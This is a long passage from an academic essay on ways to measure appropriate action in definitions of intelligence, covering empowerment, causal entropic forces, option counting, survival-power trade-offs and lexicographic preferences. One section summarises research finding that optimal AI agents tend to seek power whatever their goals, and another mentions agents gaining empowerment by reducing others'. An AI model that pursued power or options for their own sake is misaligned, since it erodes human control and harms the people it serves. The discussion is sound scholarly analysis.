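Empowerment is easy to calculate when each action has only one possible result. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that it is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Suppose an agent on a grid can see which cell it is in, and can stay there or try to move one cell north, east, south or west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. In the middle of an open floor, it can be in any of five cells after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In a sealed cell all five actions have the same result,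 so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. By this measure, an agent that moves from the corner to the middle of the floor gains 0.74 bits of power.

Empowerment is lower when the results of actions are uncertain. Someone with two buttons that reliably turn a lamp on and off has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits, and if the buttons work no better than chance, she has none.

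Empowerment gives definite answers when used as a version of A, and its high-scoring states often look like sensible places to be. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent planning five steps ahead has between 3.46 and 5.52 bits of empowerment, so it can reach about 11 cells from the worst position and 46 from the best. An agent that seeks high empowerment therefore keeps out of dead ends. Salge and colleagues hypothesise that animals with no specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, though they say the evidence is not yet conclusive.

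They also describe the main drawback, which is that an agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to go to a state that offers few options, even if someone wants it to. For example, it won't fetch a letter from the end of a narrow passage. Klyubin and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure ignores usefulness. If an animal lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that it can see, the flash adds to its empowerment whether or not it helps the animal do anything else.

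### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a physical version of keeping one's options open. They consider all the paths a system might follow over a period τ (tau) and measure how varied they are. If the system is now in state X, the entropy of its future paths is

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t)

Here x(t) is one possible path, and Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability that the system follows it from its present state x(0). The integral adds up the contributions of all the paths, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which gives entropy its physical units. If there are eight equally likely paths, the entropy is k_B ln 8, or about 2.08 k_B. With two, it is about 0.69 k_B. The causal entropic force pushes the system towards states with more varied futures:

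F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

The symbol ∇ (the gradient) stands for the direction in which the entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises, and T_c sets the strength of the push.

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four simple systems. It pushed a particle in a box to the centre, where the particle was farthest from the walls. When they applied it to a cart with a pole hanging from it, the cart swung the pole upright and balanced it, because a pole can move from there to any other angle with little effort. In the third simulation, a disc that was too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which released another disc held inside. In the last, two discs in separate compartments pulled the two ends of a string at the same time, which brought a third disc within reach. The last two simulations imitate tests that researchers have given to chimpanzees, crows and elephants.

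The formula contains no reward or list of goals, so the results seem to support a value-free measure of intelligent action. Reactions were mixed. In Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*, Simon DeDeo, who studied biological and social systems at the Santa Fe Institute, called the paper "provocative" and added, "It's not science as usual."

One criticism is that real particles don't gather at the centre of a box, as they would if a force pushed them towards places with more possible futures. Wissner-Gross and Freer drew partly on the idea that physical systems tend to produce entropy as fast as possible, but Salge and colleagues noted that attempts to derive this principle from basic physics had failed. In *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (2013), Hilbert Kappen raised the mathematical problem that there is no force if a system moves in separate steps and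 the random disturbances are the same everywhere. Each step then adds the same uncertainty wherever the system is, so every starting point has the same path entropy.

Path entropy also doesn't distinguish control from chance. A leaf in a gusty wind has very varied futures but can't choose between them. Empowerment doesn't count this variety, because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know the agent's actions.

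The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing in the *New Yorker* in 2013, objected to the idea that intelligence consists in keeping options open. An ape that prefers grapes to cucumbers takes the grapes when it can, instead of waiting to preserve the choice. People deliberately give up options when they marry, and that doesn't make them unintelligent. The objection also applies to empowerment. If power is a means, as Hobbes thought, it often makes sense to give some up to get something else, but a system scored only on the power it holds would have no reason to do so except to gain more power.

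### Average success over many goals

Goals return in the third measure. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power whatever their objectives. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state a number, and write the name of their measure in capitals:

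POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The letter s is the agent's present state. The discount rate γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. V* is the highest total of discounted rewards that the agent could expect from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward in s, because the agent is already there and can't change that. E is the average over all the reward functions in a distribution D, which lists the possible goals and how likely each one is. The fraction at the front keeps the score from growing merely because a patient agent adds up more rewards.

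We can apply this to the grid by giving each cell a random reward between 0 and 1. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it goes to the reachable cell with the highest reward. With k reachable cells, that reward is on average k/(k + 1).

| Position | Cells in reach | Empowerment | POWER (γ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 0.83 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| Sealed cell | 1 | 0 bits | 0.50 |

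Both measures rank the positions in the same order, but moving from the corner to the open floor raises empowerment by 47 per cent and POWER by only 11 per cent. Goertzel's degrees of intelligence depend on the size of such differences as well as the order. The difference in POWER also depends on the discount rate, γ. If γ is close to 1, the corner has almost the same POWER as the open floor, because a patient agent can walk out of the corner.

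These figures assume that every cell is equally likely to have the best reward. Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to the choice of D. If the only goal in D is to be shut down, the state in which the agent has been shut down and can never act again has the highest possible POWER.

Turner and colleagues respond by asking what holds for most distributions. They take any distribution, swap the rewards between states in every possible way, and compare two states under each arrangement. Suppose a prize is in one of three rooms, and one person can enter the first two rooms while another can enter only the third. The first person can reach the prize in two of the three possible cases. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one state's options include a copy of all the worthwhile options of another, it ranks higher in at least as many of these comparisons as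 it ranks lower. But this counts every arrangement equally, and they acknowledge that some goals may be more likely than others in practice.

The action that leads to higher POWER can also be the worse decision. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between an action that leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and one that leads to a state with 0.67. The second action is best for two-thirds of the reward functions, so an observer who used POWER as A would give a lower rating to the action that suits most goals.

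The assumption of perfect action causes a different problem. Anyone who can buy a lottery ticket could pick the winning numbers, but few people would say that every buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues offer a second version of POWER, which replaces the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. This solves the lottery problem, but it gives a better planner more power than a worse one in the same position. If we use power to define intelligence, the measure then already includes part of what we wanted to define.

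### Counting options

Counting options seems to avoid value judgements. A Western examiner and a Kpelle examiner who disagree about which way of sorting twenty objects is clever could still agree on how many ways there are to sort them.

The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), worked out what leads to a simple count. They ranked finite sets of options by the freedom of choice each set offers, using three axioms:

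- Any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom, since neither gives any choice.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, the comparison between them stays the same.

They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies these axioms. Under that ranking, one set offers at least as much freedom as another exactly when it contains at least as many options.

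The proof starts with small sets. By the first axiom, a train alone offers as much freedom as a bus alone. By the third axiom, adding a bicycle to both makes "train or bicycle" equal to "bus or bicycle". A bicycle alone also equals a boat alone, so adding a bus to both makes "bus or bicycle" equal to "bus or boat". "Train or bicycle" therefore equals "bus or boat", and the same argument works for any two pairs. The second axiom ranks "train or bus" above "train", and adding a boat to both ranks three options above two. When results are certain, empowerment ranks situations in the same way, because a larger count always has a larger logarithm.

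Pattanaik and Xu disliked this result and blamed the third axiom. By the first axiom, a traveller who can only take a train has as much freedom as one who can only take a blue car. If we then offer both travellers a red car, the third axiom implies that the first still has no more freedom than the second. But the second traveller, who could already take a blue car, has gained very little. To avoid this, we would need to decide how different two options must be before they count separately.

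Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as different options. Their answer depends on what the agent can sense. If it observes only the page, it has one option, and if it also feels its hands, it has two. This gives a definite count, but whoever chooses the sensors can change it.

Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom in a 1990 reply to Pattanaik and Xu. He compared a woman who regards her three options as "bad", "awful" and "gruesome" with one who regards hers as good, excellent and superb. He found it odd to conclude that the first woman has as much freedom as the second. For Sen, how much freedom a set of options gives someone depends partly on how she values those options.

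In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) give a numerical example that supports Sen. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant can offer her either seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, or controls that let her reach whichever goal she likes. With the switches, she has eight choices at each step (flip one of the seven or do nothing), so there are 512 possible histories and her empowerment is log₂ 512, or 9 bits. With the useful controls, she can go to any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or to none, so there are 13 histories and her empowerment is only 3.70 bits. Her empowerment is higher with the switches, even though she can't reach any of her goals with them, and adding more switches would widen the gap without limit.

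Ian Carter defends counting options in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He accepts that some options are much better than others, but he thinks we should keep this separate from how much freedom a person has. A woman with three terrible options is worse off than a woman with three good ones, but she isn't less free. If we give options more weight because they are valuable, saying that someone has more freedom only repeats that she has better options. Carter thinks freedom also has a value that doesn't depend on the value of any particular option. We can be wrong about what is good, and we don't know what we will want later, so we have reason to want options we can't yet see a use for.

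Counting everything can lead to strange comparisons, however. In a 1979 essay, the philosopher Charles Taylor compared communist Albania, which had banned religion, with Britain. Albania had far fewer traffic lights, and traffic lights stop people many times a day, while most people worship once a week or not at all. Taylor suggested that if freedom were only a matter of how many acts people can perform without interference, Albania might be the freer country. Someone who takes Carter's side can reply that a full count would include everything else the Albanian government prevented, such as foreign travel, and that a red light only delays a driver for a minute. A full count may rank the two countries correctly, but the ranking would then depend on how many other things the government had banned, while most people would think the ban on religion a serious loss of freedom in itself.

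### Whether power is a matter of fact

Political theorists have had a similar dispute about power. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the concept depends on values. By his definition, one party exercises power over another when it affects the other in a way contrary to the other's interests.

One of Lukes's examples comes from Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago took action against dirty air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to US Steel, which dominated Gary and whose reputation was enough to keep pollution off the political agenda, though it did very little openly. By Lukes's definition, the company exercised power over the residents if their interests lay in cleaner air. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned. But someone who thought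 the residents' main interest lay in keeping their jobs might describe the events differently, and more data about the air would not settle the disagreement.

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), Peter Morriss treats power as a kind of ability. To find out whether US Steel had the power to stop a clean-air law, we ask what would have happened if it had tried. The answer doesn't depend on whether the company did try, or on whether the law was a good one. Morriss also separates what people could do in the right circumstances from what they are able to do in their actual circumstances. A poor man can chew caviar as well as a rich man, but he would fail to get any if he tried. For Morriss, values explain why we ask about power, such as when we want to blame the company for the pollution, but they don't determine the answer.

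Morriss has the better case about single abilities. In the second edition of his book (2005), Lukes himself dropped the requirement that power harm someone's interests and accepted that power is a capacity people may never use.

Comparing overall amounts of power is harder. Lukes considers a judge who can impose the death penalty and another who can't but has a wider range of lesser sentences. The second judge has more power if we count options, but Lukes thinks the first has more, because the death penalty matters more to those who face it. We can use Morriss's analysis to work out exactly what each judge is able to do, but someone still has to decide how much each sentence counts. That decision is unnecessary if one judge can do everything the other can and more, but in most comparisons each side can do things the other can't.

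### What a measure of power leaves open

Anyone who uses power as A must specify what the power is over, because this affects the score, as do the goals and the grouping of similar options. Dahl ranked American senators by their influence on foreign policy, and separately by their influence on taxes and the economy. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that can push a box. If its sensors register only its own position, every cell has the same empowerment. If they also register the box, cells near the box have higher empowerment, although the agent can do the same things to the world in both cases.

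*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix, C, that specifies which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. For the thermostat, an observer could choose the room's temperature or the amount of fuel left, as the two observers did with their different scores.

The measure also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it looks only one step ahead, its score in the middle of a small locked room is the same as on an open field. If it looks 100 steps ahead in the maze of 100 cells, it can reach every cell from every other, so they all have the same empowerment, log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Turner and colleagues describe a state whose empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. POWER avoids that problem by using a discount rate instead of a fixed number of steps, but someone must still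 choose the rate, which determines how much the future counts. A large loan may let someone do more this month and much less next year, so whether taking it increases her power depends on which period we choose.

An observer may also want to account for the resources a system uses. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment relative to a time horizon, a level of detail and energy use, and then considers empowerment per joule. Suppose one machine has 10 bits of empowerment and uses 100 joules, while another has 5 bits and uses 10 joules. The first has twice as much empowerment, but the second has five times as much per joule.

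One system may gain power by reducing another's. In simulations by Philippe Capdepuy and colleagues, which Salge and colleagues summarise, several agents each try to increase their own empowerment. In some environments they can all do well, but in others an agent can succeed only by reducing the empowerment of other agents. If A measures only the power of the system we are judging, a man who gains ten options by locking up his neighbours acts just as appropriately as one who gains ten by building a bridge that everyone can use. If A includes the neighbours' power, we need a rule for combining the power of different people.

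### A measure built from stated requirements

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) make these choices openly. They want an AI system to increase the power of the people around it without having to guess what those people currently want. They list the properties a suitable measure should have and match each one with a feature of their formula.

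They count how many goals a person could achieve, giving less weight to unreliable success. If V(g) is the probability that she would achieve goal g if she pursued it, her power is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all her possible goals. The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, while another can choose between two coin tosses, which give her a 50 per cent chance at any of four outcomes. With ζ = 1, both have 1 bit of power. Heitzig and Potham want the measure to favour reliability, so they choose ζ = 2. The first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0.

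The probabilities in the formula take account of people's mistakes. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer someone as many options as possible, but if people choose less accurately from a longer list, more options can mean less power. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how accurately the person chooses. If β and ζ are both 2, the best number is about six. With fifty options, the person would get the one they wanted only 13 per cent of the time.

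Heitzig and Potham also state how to combine the power of different people. They want to discourage the system from concentrating power in a few hands, and above all from taking away anyone's last choice. If X is the sum inside the logarithm, which equals the number of options when every option is certain, the system tries to minimise the total of 1/X over all the people. Two people with two options each give ½ + ½, or 1. If the system leaves one of them with a single option, the total is more than 1 even if the other person now has a million. If the system instead added up everyone's bits of power, it would prefer the second arrangement, since the total would rise from 2 to about 20. The definition of ability allows that simpler sum, but Heitzig and Potham reject it because of the behaviour they want from the system.

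*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops the approach further and relies more on formal axioms. The 2025 paper called its use of a logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", but the 2026 paper derives it from seven axioms. One of these requires a person's power across two unrelated situations to equal the sum of their power in each. The axioms allow several formulas for the ability to achieve a single goal, and the paper uses the simplest, which it describes as a pragmatic choice. The value of ζ also had to be chosen, because the axioms require only that it is greater than 1.

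Under neutrality, one of the seven axioms, a person's power depends on how well she can achieve her goals, not on which goals they are. If she can achieve k goals with certainty, she has log₂ k bits of power, so in this case the measure ranks situations by counting goals, as in Pattanaik and Xu's theorem. Heitzig and Potham can exclude useless switches by leaving them off the list of goals, but every goal on the list counts equally.

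An experiment in the 2025 paper placed a simulated robot and a simulated human in a small grid with a locked door. The human was trying to reach a green square, but the robot had no information about this, and its designers had listed every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Treating all the cells alike did no harm here. But if one cell had contained the only drinking water, being able to reach it would have added no more to the human's score than being equally able to reach any other cell.

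## Ranking the same creatures by survival and by power

A measure of power seems to need to include survival if it treats the only drinking water like any other cell. Cases like the unconscious man suggest that a measure of survival also needs to include power. Combining the two requires several further decisions, and an invented example shows how much these decisions matter.

Three animals live on a shore. The barnacle can't leave its rock, so it can reach only 1 place, and its chance of surviving each day is 0.99. The crab can reach 4 places and has a daily survival chance of 0.95. The gull can reach 16 places and has a daily survival chance of 0.90. Their empowerment, the base-2 logarithm of the number of places each can reach, is 0, 2 and 4 bits. Ranking them by survival puts the barnacle first and the gull last, and ranking them by power reverses the order.

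A natural way to combine the measures is to multiply them, since a dead animal can't go anywhere. If the daily risk stays the same, the gull's chance of being alive after ten days is 0.90¹⁰, or 0.349. It will have 4 bits of power if it is alive, so its expected power is 0.349 × 4, or about 1.4 bits. The table gives the same calculation for the other animals, for a longer period, and for the number of places instead of bits.

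| | Barnacle | Crab | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival over 10 days | 0.904 | 0.599 | 0.349 |
| Survival × bits | 0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Survival × places | 0.90 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Survival over 30 days | 0.740 | 0.215 | 0.042 |
| Survival × bits | 0 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Survival × places | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

### What changes the winner

Measured in bits, the gull ranks above the crab over ten days but below it over thirty. The crab overtakes the gull on day 13, although nothing happens to either animal that day.

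The ranking also depends on the scale. Over thirty days the crab wins on both scales, but the barnacle is last in bits and second in places. If the period is between 13 and 25 days, the crab wins in bits and the gull wins in places. From day 34 the barnacle leads in places, but it can never lead in bits, because its score there is always 0, the same as a dead barnacle's.

An observer who thinks that life on one rock is worth something might add 1 to each living animal's bits before multiplying. The crab then scores highest over ten days, with about 1.8 to the gull's 1.7. If the observer adds 4 instead, the barnacle narrowly beats the crab. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of living animals by power alone, but in the product it changes how much an animal loses by dying.

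Another observer might prefer to average the two measures. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining statistics into one index, describes ways to put different quantities on a common scale first. If we divide the bits by 4, power also runs from 0 to 1, and we can average it with survival. Over thirty days the gull then gets 0.52, the barnacle 0.37 and the crab 0.36. The crab, which won when we multiplied, is now last, because an average lets the gull's range make up for its almost certain death. If we instead award three points for first place on each measure, two for second and one for third, all three animals get 4 points.

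The min-max method gives the best animal on each measure 1 and the worst 0. The barnacle and the gull tie, with an average of 0.5 each. If a petrel with 8 bits of power and almost no chance of surviving the month joins the comparison, the gull's 4 bits count as 0.5 instead of 1. The gull then falls well behind the barnacle, though neither of them has changed.

An average also needs weights. In the simple average above, raising the weight on survival from 50 to 60 per cent moves the barnacle into first place. The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", though it doesn't argue for this at length, and notes that equal weighting is also a choice of weights. We could instead choose weights by convention, as the surveyor chose metres, but watching the animals for longer wouldn't tell us which weights to use.

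A biologist could base some of these choices on facts. For example, she could set the period by the breeding season, whose length she can measure. But that makes sense only if breeding is what matters, and gulls and barnacles have different breeding seasons. A tern with the barnacle's safety and the gull's range would rank first without any of these choices, because it would come first under any rule that rewards both measures.

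### Whether every pair of states is comparable

All these rules give each animal one number, as Goertzel assumed A would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), we can assign numbers that match a ranking of finitely many options exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever one option is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.

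Completeness is the more doubtful requirement. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems with numerical rewards, assume that a single reward can express any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) works out which axioms a goal must satisfy for this to be true, and completeness is one of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions whether we should always accept completeness. It suggests that happiness and justice may not be comparable, and cites the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, but has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

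An observer might be unable to rank the barnacle against the gull, and find the comparison just as hard if the gull could reach 17 places instead of 16. Giving the original two animals the same number would misrepresent her view, because the gull with 17 places would then have to rank above the barnacle. She thinks that neither animal ranks above the other and that they don't tie, and no pair of real numbers can express this.

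One reply is that people have to choose anyway. If a warden can save only one of the two animals from an oil spill, she will save one, and economists who define preference by choice would say that she has compared them. But her choice doesn't show that she judged that animal to be more intelligent. Another reply, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that a ranking may have gaps as long as someone could fill them in without contradiction. This doesn't settle which of the three animals ranks first, because there are several consistent ways to fill the gaps, and they put different animals first.

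### Absolute priority

Suppose an observer always ranks a state with a better chance of survival higher, and uses power only to break ties. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second if the first letters match.

No real-valued function can represent this ranking if both quantities vary continuously. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2007) traces this standard result to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. For any chance of survival s, a state with 4 bits of power must get a higher number than a state with 0 bits, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different values of s can't overlap, because a higher chance of survival beats any amount of power. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have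 to be at least as many fractions as values of s. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

The problem disappears if we round survival and power. Kohli and Jedidi note that numerical functions can represent lexicographic preferences when the quantities take discrete values. If we record survival in whole percentages and power in whole bits from 0 to 9, we can multiply the percentage by ten and add the bits. A state with 61 per cent and 0 bits gets 610, so it ranks above a state with 60 per cent and 9 bits, which gets 609. But the more finely we round survival, the rarer ties in survival become, until power hardly ever affects the ranking.

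Rounding doesn't help when the observer has to weigh chances. Suppose a bird can be dead, safe but hungry, or safe and fed, and the observer thinks a meal is never worth any chance of death, however small. If dead scores minus a million, hungry 1 and fed 2, then a gamble with a one-in-ten-million chance of death and a meal otherwise has an average score of about 1.9. It therefore beats staying hungry, contrary to the observer's view. If death scores even lower, a gamble with a small enough chance of death still beats staying hungry.

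*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) analyses preferences of this kind. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, which requires that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle option. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying the other standard axioms can still be represented by lists of numbers compared in dictionary order. Two numbers are enough if a single outcome is "infinitely bad" and the preferences among all the others are continuous. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent gives up a large reward to take a safer route, but chooses the larger reward when both routes are equally risky.

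A common reply is that hardly anyone gives survival absolute priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who would refuse any gamble between death and $10 would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might kill them. This is good evidence of how people treat small risks, but an observer could still hold a machine to a stricter standard. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue for keeping several objectives separate, partly because they think a single reward creates unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

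### The Archimedean trap

*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) raises a related problem that doesn't involve chance. The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that if we keep adding the same positive number, however small, we eventually pass any other number. Suppose there is an endless series of states, each significantly better than the one before, and another state that is significantly better than all of them. If "significantly better" always means scoring at least some fixed amount higher, the scores in the series must eventually pass the score of the state that is better than all of them.

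In one of Alexander's examples, a robotic surgeon might have an endless series of bad procedures available, each significantly worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. Real surgeons may never face such a series, so Alexander also gives an example from mathematical theories, where he can show that the structure exists. Each theory in the series proves that the previous one is consistent, and a further theory proves that all of them together are consistent. He accepts that writing such theories may look like a contrived task, but argues that a generally intelligent system should at least be able to attempt it.

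He also considers the objection that a very large number is as good as an infinite one. Suppose a red button always pays 1, while a blue button pays an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, and nothing in between. If we replace the infinite reward with a million, the blue button looks better at first. But after press 1,048,576, the next reward takes another 1,048,576 presses, and the red button pays more than a million in that time, so the finite score then wrongly favours the red button.

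Alexander's proof is correct, but it needs an endless series whose steps never shrink below a fixed size. If we only want to preserve the order, we can assign the series the values ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, and assign 2 to the state above them. In *Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel also tells readers to assume a finite set of states for his technical definitions, so the series would have to end. The bird that refuses every risk of death needs only three states, so it is a more serious problem for his assumption.

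Alexander suggests either telling a system which of two results is better, without assigning a number to either, or using a number system that includes infinite quantities. He thinks the surreal numbers, which contain the real numbers along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones, are the most promising, though he hesitates to call them practical.

### Ranking and measuring

Even when numbers can represent a ranking, we may not be able to average them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two gambles, each with two equally likely results. The first gamble's results score 2 and 4, and the second's score 0 and 5, so the averages are 3 and 2.5. If the scores only record an order, we can change the 5 to 10, because it was already the highest. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher. Any version of A that averages over possible results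 therefore needs more than an order, as Goertzel's degrees of intelligence do.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure these distances by asking about gambles. Suppose an observer can have the crab's 4 places for certain, or gamble between the gull's 16 places and the barnacle's 1. We ask her what chance of getting 16 would make the two options equally good to her. If she says one in two, her scores are spaced like bits, because the crab's 2 bits are halfway between the barnacle's 0 and the gull's 4. If she says one in five, they are spaced like the raw number of places, because 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 1 is 4.

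Her answer leaves the zero point open, as with temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at different points. We would also have to ask her about gambles that include death before using the product of survival and power, since adding 1 or 4 to the animals' bits changed the winner. The method can therefore settle the scale for one observer, but it does so by measuring her preferences, and someone else who knows just as much about barnacles may give different answers.

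### Satisfaction as a common measure

Gershenson's *Intelligence as information processing* (2021) proposes a definition that seems to avoid the choice between survival and power. An agent is intelligent if it transforms information in a way that increases its satisfaction, σ (sigma), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent has achieved its goals. Gershenson lists survival and power as possible goals, along with happiness, control, sustainability and understanding. On this view, A measures how far an agent has achieved whatever goals it has, rather than survival or power in themselves.

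This puts every goal on the same scale, but it doesn't make the scores comparable for ranking. If the barnacle's only goal is to stay on its rock, its satisfaction is 1 for as long as it lives. If the gull's goal is to visit all 16 places today and it visits 8, its satisfaction is 0.5. The barnacle scores higher because its goal is easier. We could compare increases in satisfaction instead, but the barnacle could not then show intelligence, because its satisfaction can't rise. And if the gull wants both to travel and to live, we need weights again to calculate its satisfaction.

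Gershenson acknowledges that an observer defines an agent's goals, boundaries and scale. He allows the agent to be a single organism or a whole colony, so the honeybee's sting could lower the bee's satisfaction and raise the hive's. He also suggests that all the goals on his list are forms of information propagation, and that an intelligent agent will therefore propagate its own information. This would provide a single measure, but it would not be neutral, because a hermit who comes to understand something and tells nobody has achieved his goal while spreading very little information.

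### Reporting a combined measure

The OECD handbook recommends that anyone who publishes a combined index should test how far the ranking depends on the way they built it, and should let readers see the separate figures behind the total. For a combined version of A, a useful report would state:

- the unit, meaning what has to survive (the gull or its colony, for example) and what counts as one place in reach;
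- the horizon, and why it is that long;
- the scale, including whether power is in bits or places and what score death gets;
- the weights and the combining rule, including any weights that are equal, or that come from averaging over many possible measures;
- which changes to these choices alter the ranking, and at what point.

On the shore, the gull ranks first over ten days if we multiply survival by bits and give death the same score as life on one rock. The crab overtakes the gull if the period is at least 13 days, or if being alive is worth at least about 0.8 of a bit in its own right.

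## Letting the system set its own measure

In the shore example, an observer decided how long a period to consider and how much to value a living barnacle. Someone might object that this is unfair to the animals. A gull has its own likes and fears, and a person revises her aims many times during her life, so perhaps A should be whatever measure the system has set for itself.

### The regress of measures

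Goertzel's reply to this objection in *Structure of Intelligence* was to ask how a system could evolve its A intelligently. Written out, the argument behind his question has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A system acts intelligently to the extent that it does well by some measure of appropriateness.
2. A system can set its own measure, A₁.
3. Setting A₁ is something the system does, so we have to ask how intelligently it did it.
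4. To answer, we need another measure, A₂, that scores the choice of A₁.
5. If the system also set A₂, the same question arises about A₂, and so on without end.
6. Therefore, at some point we have to use a measure that the system did not intelligently set for itself.

The first premise is Goertzel's definition, and anyone who thinks acting appropriately isn't a matter of maximising something will reject it. The second premise is hard to deny for people. Goertzel's theory is compatible with it, because he allows one part of a mind to be intelligent with respect to another. For example, one part of a chess player's mind might decide whether she is playing to win or to teach her daughter, while another looks for the moves.

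We may not have to judge how intelligently a system set its measure. A boy who takes up chess because his sister plays it hasn't done anything clever, but we can still judge how well he plays. If we never judge how intelligently the system set A₁, we don't need A₂, and the regress doesn't start.

If a system sets its own measure, however, we have to accept any measure it sets. A student who fails an exam could decide that her only goal had been to sit in the hall for three hours, and by that measure she would have fully succeeded. Most people would say that she changed her goal to fit the result, and to say this we have to judge the change by something other than her new measure. We aren't logically required to ask how well a system set its measure, but we need to if we want to compare systems that are free to choose easy ones.

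A₂ could be the same as A₁, so that the system's measure scores its own adoption, but almost every measure passes this test. If a measure rewards only keeping a heater off, then adopting one that rewards warmth would be a mistake by that measure, because the heater would be turned on. A few measures fail. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick noted that people who aim only at their own happiness tend to be less happy than people who care about other things. Still, the test leaves a huge number of measures and no way to choose between them.

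A₂ could also be the measure that the system had before. A lawyer considering becoming a nurse can ask whether the change makes sense by the standards she has now. She acquired those standards by changing earlier ones, and so on back to the likes and dislikes she had as a baby, where the series ends. She didn't set those intelligently, so Goertzel's conclusion still holds. But nobody else chose them for her either. A baby's taste for milk comes from natural selection, which doesn't judge anything. The regress therefore shows that some measure has to come from outside the system's own intelligent choices, but not that it began as somebody's value judgement.

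### Standards from outside and standards of one's own

The working definition that Meystel gave his advisory board came from James Albus. In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, Albus (1991) meant it to cover everything from a thermostat to Einstein, and he placed the ultimate goal and the criteria of success outside the system in every case. Designers, programmers and operators usually set them for a machine, while natural selection sets the criteria for a living creature, whose ultimate goal is to propagate its genes. The system therefore never sets its own measure, so the regress can't start.

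Albus nevertheless gives the system some values. He lists value judgement as one of the four elements of intelligence, alongside sensory processing, world modelling and behaviour generation. He also says that a system's degree of intelligence depends partly on the values stored in its memory. On this view, a squirrel's fear of falling is part of its equipment, like its eyesight, and can help or hinder the spread of its genes.

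The neuroscientist Walter Freeman replied to this definition on 31 March 2000, in a message that appears in *The Preliminary Discussions*. He thought it left out that an intelligent device must be able to create its own subgoals and to judge, "by criteria of its own design", what is appropriate and whether it has succeeded. But he added that the device does this in the context of an ultimate goal, which the agent that built it prescribes.

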